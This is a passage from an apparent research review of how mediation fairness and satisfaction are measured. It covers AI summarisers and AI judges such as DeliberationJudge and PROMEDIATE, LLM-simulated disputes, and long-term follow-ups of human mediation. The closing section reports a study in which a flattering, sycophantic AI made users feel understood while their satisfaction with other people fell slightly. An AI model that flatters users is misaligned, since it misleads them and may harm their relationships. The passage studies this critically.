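These findings conflict less than they appear to. Respecting a demand is different from respecting the person who makes it, and the discussions contained little conflict. A silent member may have felt included by listening. One member who said little drew pictures and contributed in writing. Counting spoken contributions would understate that person's participation, and counting messages may have done the same for the quiet members of Google DeepMind's chat groups.

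The facilitators' complaints are harder to dismiss. The organisers had emphasised common ground from the start, and most facilitators the researchers interviewed thought that members had too few chances to challenge one another. One organiser replied that it depends on "your bar". The assembly did well by the standard of a good conversation between strangers on an emotional subject, but not by that of rigorous argument. A member survey about inclusion and respect could not detect the lack of rigorous argument, because discussions without challenges are usually pleasant.

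The coding also revealed influence that members might not have noticed. Facilitators introduced a new idea in about 31% of their contributions and took a position in 15%. An outside observer can check an AI facilitator for the same kinds of influence. This matters because the facilitators in DeepMind's experiment seem to have affected which charity got money.

### DeliberationBank: thousands of opinions

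Trained observers are slow and expensive, and a national consultation can produce thousands of opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents DeliberationBank, a dataset for training and testing an automatic substitute for these observers. The researchers collected written opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.

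Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people judging each one. Each person wrote an opinion on the question, scored one summary from 1 to 5 on four scales, and compared it with a second summary on the same scales.

| Scale | What people judged |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | How well the summary captured their own opinion |
| Informativeness | Whether it contained varied, detailed information without repetition |
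| Neutrality | Whether it was balanced and free of biased language |
| Policy approval | Whether it seemed suitable for making decisions |

Representativeness comes closest to representational fairness. But the raters were outsiders whose opinions had not gone into the summary. If a rater gave a 1, the model may have ignored a view like theirs, or nobody in the sample may have expressed one.

The researchers used 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of judgements to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four scores. They then had 18 models write summaries of 10 to 300 opinions and used DeliberationJudge to score each summary against every opinion in the sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' overall averages ranged from 0.550 to 0.622. Scores improved as the samples grew to about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

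To find out whether summaries neglect minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and a more open one about how AI changes people's lives. They also asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes got lower representativeness scores than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

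On the original 1-to-5 rating scale, a gap of 0.08 equals about 0.64 of a point, and a gap of 0.02 about 0.16. This is because DeliberationJudge's range from 0 to 1 covers eight rating points, as the researchers stretched the scale to include the comparisons.

The researchers also looked for unusual opinions without relying on what people said about themselves, by turning each opinion into an embedding and selecting the roughly 10% most isolated compared with their nearest neighbours. These opinions scored lower than the others by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size did not cause the gaps.

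### Who knows that they are in the minority?

The people who felt they were in the minority were mostly not the ones with unusual opinions. Of everyone in at least one of these two groups, fewer than 10% were in both. One person made the rare argument that tariffs could restart conversations about race, but did not report being in the minority. Another wanted more data before judging tariffs and did report being in the minority, although many others had written something similar.

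For tariffs, the paper gives the overlap between people who felt they were in the minority and people with unusual opinions as 9.0% of the two groups combined, and also as an "intersection rate" of 1.8%. If the second figure is a share of all 1,000 people, about 18 belonged to both groups, which implies that the groups had about 110 and 108 members respectively. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 12 people. By this rough estimate, people's sense of being in the minority was only slightly better than chance at identifying unusual opinions.

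But this does not mean that people are poor judges of whether most others disagree with them. On tariffs, the researchers looked for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and neutral respondents, so an opponent with ordinary reasons would not count as unusual, even if only a tenth of the country opposed tariffs. The survey question, however, probably made people think about which side they were on. Comparing their answers with the actual number on each side would be a fairer test.

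Organisers still have a problem if they rely on participants to report omissions. If an AI mediator asked everyone who felt overlooked to check the draft, then on these figures about 90 of the 108 people with unusual arguments about tariffs would not come forward on that basis. Organisers could ask participants directly whether the draft includes their main reason. Participants can answer that without knowing how common the reason is.

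The gaps come from DeliberationJudge's predictions, not from minority members' own ratings. DeliberationJudge was trained mostly on ordinary opinions, so it may be worse at recognising an unusual opinion when a summary puts it in different words. It would then predict a gap even if the summaries were equally faithful to everyone. The random groups cannot rule this out, because they consist mostly of ordinary opinions. Asking a few hundred of the people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries would settle whether the gaps are real.

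### How well AI judges match people

The researchers tested general-purpose language models as judges before training their own, DeliberationJudge. Each model received the same instructions and material as the human raters, including the rater's written opinion. The models' correlations with the human scores were no higher than 0.4 on any scale. In a later test, DeliberationJudge reached a correlation of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. It took about 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the others took more than 8.

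A correlation of 0.48 means that DeliberationJudge's scores account for about 23% of the variation in human ratings. The scores are weak evidence of how any one person would rate a summary, but some of the remaining variation is noise that no judge could predict. If people's repeat ratings of the same summary correlated with their first ratings at 0.5, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. DeliberationBank cannot be used to estimate the true limit, because each set of scores came from one person rating once. Having everyone rate each draft twice, as Bakker and colleagues did, would have helped.

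Averages over many people are more reliable, so DeliberationJudge may still be useful for comparing models. For the five models that wrote the original summaries, its ranking closely matched the human ranking on neutrality (a correlation of 0.90). Its results were least convincing on representativeness, the scale that matters most for minorities. The correlation there was 0.60, and with only five models, a random order would do at least that well about one time in six.

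*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI judge differently, to track how closely the parties to a negotiation agree. Language models play the parties in six scenarios from Harvard Law School's training materials, including contract talks between a drug company and a health insurer. After each message, GPT-4.1 infers the speaker's position on each topic mentioned and scores how closely each pair of parties agrees. In the hardest scenarios, a mediator designed to recognise social and emotional problems raised agreement by 10.65 percentage points, compared with 7.01 for a generic mediator.

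Liu and colleagues checked the judge against three computer-science students, taking the majority view.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Working out a speaker's position | Students accepted 83.5% and rejected 11% |
| Telling which of two passages shows more agreement | Same answer in 91% of cases |
| Rating the mediator as low, medium or high | Same band in 90% of cases |

These results are better than the correlations in DeliberationBank, but the tasks are easier. Telling a high-agreement passage from a low-agreement one is simpler than detecting a 3.6-point difference between two mediators. The three broad bands also hide that the students rated mediators about half a point higher than the judge did.

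None of the tasks concerned fairness. If the insurer conceded every topic, agreement would rise, and the judge would be right to report it. A cooperative tone also counts towards the score, so conceding politely would raise it further. An AI judge of this kind can replace a person who reads transcripts and records the parties' positions. Somebody else has to decide whether the changes in those positions were fair, perhaps by checking which side made most of the concessions.

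### When AI plays the disputants

*PROMEDIATE* uses AI for both the parties and the judge. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* does too, in more than 14,000 mediations generated from 330 real civil disputes in China. At the end of each mediation, the simulated parties accept or reject the settlement and, unlike in *PROMEDIATE*, rate their own satisfaction from 0 to 100. A separate AI judge uses the same scale to score how far the parties reached a consensus.

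The researchers varied the parties' instructions. Accommodating parties, for example, put the other side's interests first.

| Instructions to all parties | All accepted | Consensus | Satisfaction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular style | 82% | 70.96 | 54.77 | 16.19 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 76.25 | 61.10 | 15.15 |
| Compromising | 99% | 75.25 | 58.67 | 16.58 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 75.50 | 53.35 | 22.15 |

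The paper interprets the accommodating parties' results as "surface-level consensus", in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. Their scores, 75.50 for consensus and 53.35 for satisfaction, are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Consensus was at least 15 points higher than satisfaction under the other three instructions too, so the accommodating instruction added only about 6 points to the usual difference.

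The pattern is plausible for people, but these simulations cannot confirm it. Language models are trained on many accounts of people who give way and regret it, so a model playing such a person may give a low satisfaction score because it is reproducing those accounts. A match between its scores and theories of conflict is therefore weak evidence for those theories, and its scores cannot replace a real tenant's answer.

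Legal experts also had trouble judging satisfaction from the outside. Three of them rated the parties' satisfaction in 50 of the simulated cases, and they had low agreement with one another (kappa 0.344). The AI judge agreed with their majority view about as well (0.358). It agreed more closely with experts on consensus (0.519) and on the risk that a dispute would end up in court (0.672), each rated by three other experts. Both human and AI outsiders may therefore be better at judging the state of a dispute than how the parties feel about it.

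Simulations are more useful for checking a mediator against a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's satisfaction. In the same study, human experts listed the legal provisions relevant to each dispute. The model used as the standard mediator cited only 30% of them, or 36% when it could search a legal database. In 82% of cases, all the simulated parties still accepted the settlement. A settlement can be lawful even if the mediator doesn't cite the relevant law, but parties can't insist on a provision they never hear about.

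Researchers also know simulated parties' preferences exactly, because they write those preferences themselves. In *PROMEDIATE*, each party starts with a ranking of the options on every topic. Researchers could run the same negotiation many times, making one party accommodating in half of the runs and competitive in the others, and record which options that party got. If it got its first or second choice on 70% of topics when competitive but only 40% when accommodating, the mediator would be unfair by the standard that people should not lose out for being polite. Its designers could then try to correct the problem before any real disputant used it.

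## Follow-up studies: whether early ratings predict later results

Real parties, unlike simulated ones, have to live with a settlement, so researchers can contact them months or years later to find out how it went. If early ratings predict good results, that counts in their favour, but it is evidence of fairness only if the later results are related to fairness.

| Later measure | Connection with fairness |
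|---|---|
| Compliance: people did what they had agreed to do | None directly, though people may keep a promise more willingly if they consider it fair |
| Return to court | None directly, since people also go back to enforce a fair agreement |
| Relationship between the parties | Some connection with procedural fairness, if respectful treatment in mediation improved it |
| Later satisfaction | Perceived fairness at most, mixed with outcome favourability |
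| Regret about having agreed | Distributive fairness, if the person has since learned what they were entitled to |

A group statement usually doesn't require the group's members to do anything, so a follow-up study can't measure compliance. The closest equivalent is to ask members later whether the statement still reflects their view, which bears on representational fairness.

### Seventy-three disputes in Buffalo

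In the most direct test, Pruitt and colleagues (*Long-Term Success in Mediation*, 1993) recorded 73 sessions of about 75 minutes each at a community mediation centre in Buffalo, New York, and analysed what people said. They interviewed the complainant (who had brought the dispute) and the respondent immediately after the session and again four to eight months later.

Short-term success meant reaching an agreement, achieving one's goals and being satisfied on the day. Long-term success meant that the other party complied, the parties got on better and no new problems arose. According to Resolution Systems Institute, 63 of the 73 sessions ended in agreement. At the second interview, 59% of complainants and 62% of respondents said that the other party had kept to the agreement, and 76% of each group reported no new problems.

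Pruitt and colleagues found no relationship between short-term and long-term success. Agreements that gave people what they wanted worked no better in the long run than agreements that didn't. Clear and feasible agreements did no better either.

How the session went was a better predictor of long-term success, which was more likely if the parties had worked on the problem together and if they had thought the procedure was fair. When respondents thought the mediation had been fair, complainants later reported better results on every long-term measure.

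This is more convincing than a link between two answers from the same person, because a respondent who rates everything highly cannot raise the complainant's ratings. A likely explanation is that the respondent often has to change something, such as turning down the music or repaying a loan, and does so more willingly after a fair hearing. Respondents' satisfaction with the agreement did not predict success, as it should have if the explanation were instead that respondents who had to do little called the mediation fair and complied readily.

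The sample of 63 agreements was small, so researchers would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, and less if they lost touch with some of the parties. They would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.5. The study counts against a strong link between early satisfaction and later success, but it could have missed a weak one. There is some reason to suspect a weak link, because *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation*, which covers 73 hearings at two centres in New York State, reports that joint problem solving also made agreement and immediate satisfaction more likely. The positive findings need caution too, because Pruitt and colleagues examined many features of the sessions and some could have predicted success by chance.

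An endorsement score for an AI-drafted settlement resembles the satisfaction measure used in Buffalo, which did not predict any later results, while a question about how fairly the AI mediator ran the process is closer to the Buffalo measure that predicted at least one.

### Do people pay because they agreed to?

Compliance is easiest to study when it means paying money. For *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, McEwen and Maiman (1984) sampled 403 disputes over up to $800 in Maine's small claims courts. They interviewed the parties four to eight weeks after the mediation or trial, and telephoned again 6 to 18 months after the case if the debt was still not fully paid. Respondents were nearly twice as likely to comply fully with a mediated settlement as with a judge's order. McEwen and Maiman attributed this mainly to consent, arguing that people feel more bound by a promise than by a command.

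Neil Vidmar, whose formula for small claims leaves out any amount the respondent admits owing, objected that the type of case explains much of the difference. In the Ontario court he studied, mediation settled 74% of cases in which the respondent admitted part of the debt, compared with 51% of cases in which the respondent denied owing anything. Someone who already accepts part of a debt is more likely to pay, whoever sets the amount.

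McEwen and Maiman (1986) replied in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics* by separating the two kinds of case in Vidmar's data. The table shows how many respondents paid at least part of what they owed.

| Ontario cases | After mediation | After a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 61% |
| Debt partly admitted | 93% | 84% |
| Debt wholly denied | 100% | 48% |

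If the judges had heard the same mix of cases as the mediators, about 76% of respondents would have paid something after a judgment instead of 61%, closing nearly half of the gap with mediation. But in both kinds of case, respondents were still more likely to pay something after mediation. The 100% figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight cases.

People also needed less legal pressure to pay after mediation. Among respondents in Maine who paid, 84% of those with a mediated settlement paid before the claimant took further legal action, compared with 51% of those with a judgment. Vidmar had found a similar difference in Ontario, whether or not the respondent had admitted part of the debt.

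McEwen and Maiman also controlled for how fair respondents thought the outcome was, and mediation still affected compliance. Respondents therefore seem to have paid partly because they had promised to, whatever they thought of the terms. If so, compliance is a poor measure even of perceived fairness.

### Ratings on the day and months later

*Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, 2016) compared people who went through alternative dispute resolution (ADR), mostly mediation on the day of the trial, with people who came to court on days when no mediator was there. The researchers surveyed 461 people in Baltimore and Montgomery County, about half of whom went through ADR, and included several later measures. Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter also reported the comparison in a 2017 article,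 *What Difference Does ADR Make?*

After an average of about four months, people who had gone through ADR were more likely to say that their relationship with the other party had improved, the outcome was working and they were satisfied with it. The researchers also checked court records for a year. After adjusting for differences between cases, they estimated that a case settled in ADR had a 21% chance of returning to court for enforcement, compared with 42% for all other cases.

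The second group included people who had tried ADR and failed to settle, so the difference may be partly because easier disputes settle. Cases that the parties settled on their own in the hallway would make a better comparison. These were not significantly less likely to return than other cases, but there were only 15. Non-response is also a problem, because Charkoudian and colleagues reached only 166 of the 402 people they tried to call.

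This comparison shows how two procedures turned out. People rated the fairness of the outcome on the day, but the researchers did not use those ratings to predict the later results. A companion report, the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), comes closer to doing so. Observers coded what mediators did, and the researchers linked each technique to ratings on the day and to results months later.

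| What happened in the session | On the day | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More time in private meetings with one party | Less satisfied, felt more pressure, outcome seemed less fair | Less belief that they could make a difference, more returns to court |
| Mediator asked the parties for solutions | Felt more listened to and less pressured | Fewer returns to court |
| Mediator offered opinions and solutions | No significant difference | Less satisfied, outcome working less well |
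| Parties reached an agreement | More satisfied, outcome seemed fairer | No significant difference |

Early ratings were lower with private meetings and higher when mediators asked participants for solutions, and later results followed the same pattern. But early ratings did not predict the later dissatisfaction with mediators who offered their own solutions. They were also higher when people reached an agreement, although the agreement made no clear difference later. This doesn't contradict the first Maryland study, because that study compared agreements in ADR with all other cases, including trials.

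An AI mediator that writes a settlement and recommends it does what the third row describes. One that drafts a settlement from the parties' own suggestions and asks for their reactions is closer to the second row. Many AI mediators also talk to each party privately, but often instead of holding a joint meeting, so the first row may not apply to them.

These are correlations, and mediators may have used private meetings or offered solutions when a dispute was going badly. The researchers tried to control for this by measuring hostility and earlier police involvement. Their later analyses covered only about 90 people or cases, and they tested so many techniques and outcomes that one or two of the links could be due to chance.

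### Custody arrangements after twelve years

Random assignment avoids the problem of easier cases going to mediation. In *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation*, Emery and colleagues (2001) followed up parents whose custody disputes had been randomly assigned to mediation or the usual court process twelve years earlier. They had data on 52 parents from the mediation group and 48 from the court group.

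| Twelve years later | Mediation | Usual court process |
|---|---|---|
| Non-resident parents who saw their children at least once a week | 30% | 9% |
| Non-resident parents who saw them at most once in the past year | 15% | 39% |
| Average number of changes to the custody agreement | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Non-resident parents in the mediation group also had more say in bringing up the children, without more conflict between the parents. The groups were small, so 30% and 9% are about eight parents and two parents. *Divorce Mediation and Resolution of Child Custody Disputes* (Dillon and Emery, 1996) had reported a similar difference in contact after nine years.

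Satisfaction fell over the years in both groups, especially among fathers. But Emery and colleagues report that fathers who had mediated were still much more satisfied than fathers who had gone to court, while mothers in the two groups differed little. The fathers who mediated had also been more satisfied from the start. This is good evidence that a difference in average ratings between two procedures can last, but it does not show that an individual father's early rating predicted how things went for him.

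The mediated arrangements were fairer by the standard that both parents should stay involved in their children's lives, but might not be by others. The fathers may have been pleased only because the result favoured them. The mothers' ratings give no sign that it came at the mothers' expense, but with only about 25 mothers in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The mediated agreements also changed more over time. Emery and colleagues think that most of the changes came from cooperation and flexibility, as when parents adjust a schedule because a child has changed schools. A court that counted every change as a failure would have preferred the alternative to mediation, even though more children lost touch with a parent after it.

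Mediation may have had a drawback that measures of contact and satisfaction don't capture. Sbarra and Emery's reanalysis of the data, *Coparenting Conflict, Nonacceptance, and Depression*, found that twelve years later, parents who had mediated were less accepting of the end of their marriage. Perhaps it is harder to move on from someone you still talk to regularly. A parent might have this difficulty without regretting the custody agreement, and might still consider it perfectly fair.

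### When early feelings last

Some studies find that early satisfaction persists. In York County, Pennsylvania, parents in custody mediation filled in a feedback form at the end of each session and received another by post six to nine months later. According to Resolution Systems Institute's summary of results for 301 people from 169 cases, short-term and long-term satisfaction were related, and people were more satisfied if they had reached an agreement. California Courts similarly report that, up to two years after their first interview, custody clients who had agreed in mediation were more satisfied than those who had reached an impasse.

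Job negotiations provide even clearer evidence. Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, surveyed people who had negotiated a job offer, then surveyed them again a year later. Those who had initially felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and job, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these.

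This result is evidence against the view that early ratings reflect only a passing mood. It is also a serious reason to trust the people affected, because an outsider who looked only at the salary would have predicted less accurately how they would feel.

These studies conflict with the Buffalo study less than they seem to. In York County and in the job study, researchers compared each person's early feelings with their later ones. Some people are easily pleased and will give high marks both times. In Buffalo, Pruitt and colleagues asked mostly about things that depended on somebody else, such as whether the other party had complied. A person's early satisfaction may well predict their own later feelings without predicting what the other party does.

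People can also stay satisfied with an unfair result. Suppose two people start the same job with the same experience, one on $60,000 and the other on $66,000. The lower-paid one had a friendly negotiation and is still happy with the pay a year later. By the standard of equal pay for equal work, that salary was unfair the whole time, and the person might stop being happy with it after learning what the colleague earns.

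### Why a lasting agreement can be unfair

Suppose the landlord in the deposit dispute pays the agreed £200 at once because it is much less than the £1,000 the tenant was owed. The tenant does not go back to court, moves away and has no further trouble with the landlord. The settlement does well on all three follow-up measures (compliance, return to court and new problems), but it is still badly unfair by the standard of the lease.

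An unfairly small settlement can make compliance more likely, because a small debt is easier to pay than a large one. The women in Albuquerque who received an average of 6 cents per dollar claimed had settlements that cost the other side very little. In Maine, 76% of mediated cases ended with an amount between nothing and the full claim, compared with 34% of judgments. Respondents who lost in court therefore had to pay the full claim more often, which may be one reason fewer of them complied.

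When the weaker party has to pay, they may comply because they fear the consequences of not paying. McEwen and Maiman thought it "probably not uncommon" for a weak party to give in to an unfair settlement under pressure. They argued that such a person still bears some responsibility for the agreement, because they could have refused. That may be a good reason to hold people to their agreements, but it doesn't make the terms fair.

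They proposed a more useful practical test of consent here, which is that a procedure offers a real choice if people do turn down tentative agreements. Mediation in Maine passes this test because about 35% of cases ended without a settlement. If nearly everyone accepted an AI mediator's proposals, the mediator would look successful by its settlement rate, but there would be less evidence that people felt free to refuse.

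Regret could be a better measure of distributive fairness than compliance, provided people first learn what they gave up. Suppose 100 tenants settle deposit disputes and 80 call the settlement fair on the day. Six months later, researchers tell each tenant what the lease entitled them to and ask whether they would accept the same settlement again. If 32 of the 80 and 15 of the other 20 say no, the early ratings had some predictive value, because 40% of the tenants who called the settlement fair regretted it, compared with 75% of the rest. But 32 of the 47 who said no had called the settlement fair, so a court that followed up only with tenants who hadn't would miss most of the regret.

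### Few programmes look back

Follow-up data are scarce even for human mediators. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 37 studies from 1980 to 2004. Far fewer programmes had usable comparisons for outcomes that took time to measure.

| Outcome | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 15 |
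| Satisfaction with the process | 11 |
| Perceived fairness | 10 |
| Compliance, as people perceived it | 5 |
| Long-term satisfaction | 1 |

Compliance was 16 percentage points higher on average with mediation than with the alternatives, but this figure comes from five programmes, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 points. Long-term satisfaction was also higher with mediation, by 15 points, but there was only one estimate, and the Department of Justice Canada rightly draws no conclusion from it.

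### Three weeks with a flattering AI

The experiments with AI mediators described earlier measured people's reactions during the session or soon after it, so they cannot show whether anyone kept to an agreement or still supported a group statement months later. The closest longer-term evidence is about AI advice and covers three weeks.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Every other day, those with an AI discussed personal matters with it, such as a relationship or a career decision, and rated each conversation.

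People with the flattering AI felt more understood than people with the neutral one and found the conversations more helpful. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks. But they did not feel better understood by other people, and they ended up slightly less satisfied with their social interactions outside the study (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). They spent about as much time with others as before.

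The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, the ratings of each conversation did not show this difference. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

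A further experiment, with 1,099 people, is more reassuring for mediation. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the flattering AI blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than people who used the neutral AI. The short-term experiments in which flattery made people surer that they were right had compared it with criticism, not with a neutral AI.

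Nobody in the three-week study had to reach an agreement, so its results may not carry over to disputes. To find out, researchers could randomly assign separated parents to a flattering or a neutral AI mediator and ask each parent a year later how well the other was keeping to the arrangements. As in Buffalo, they would then be checking each person's early rating against someone else's report.
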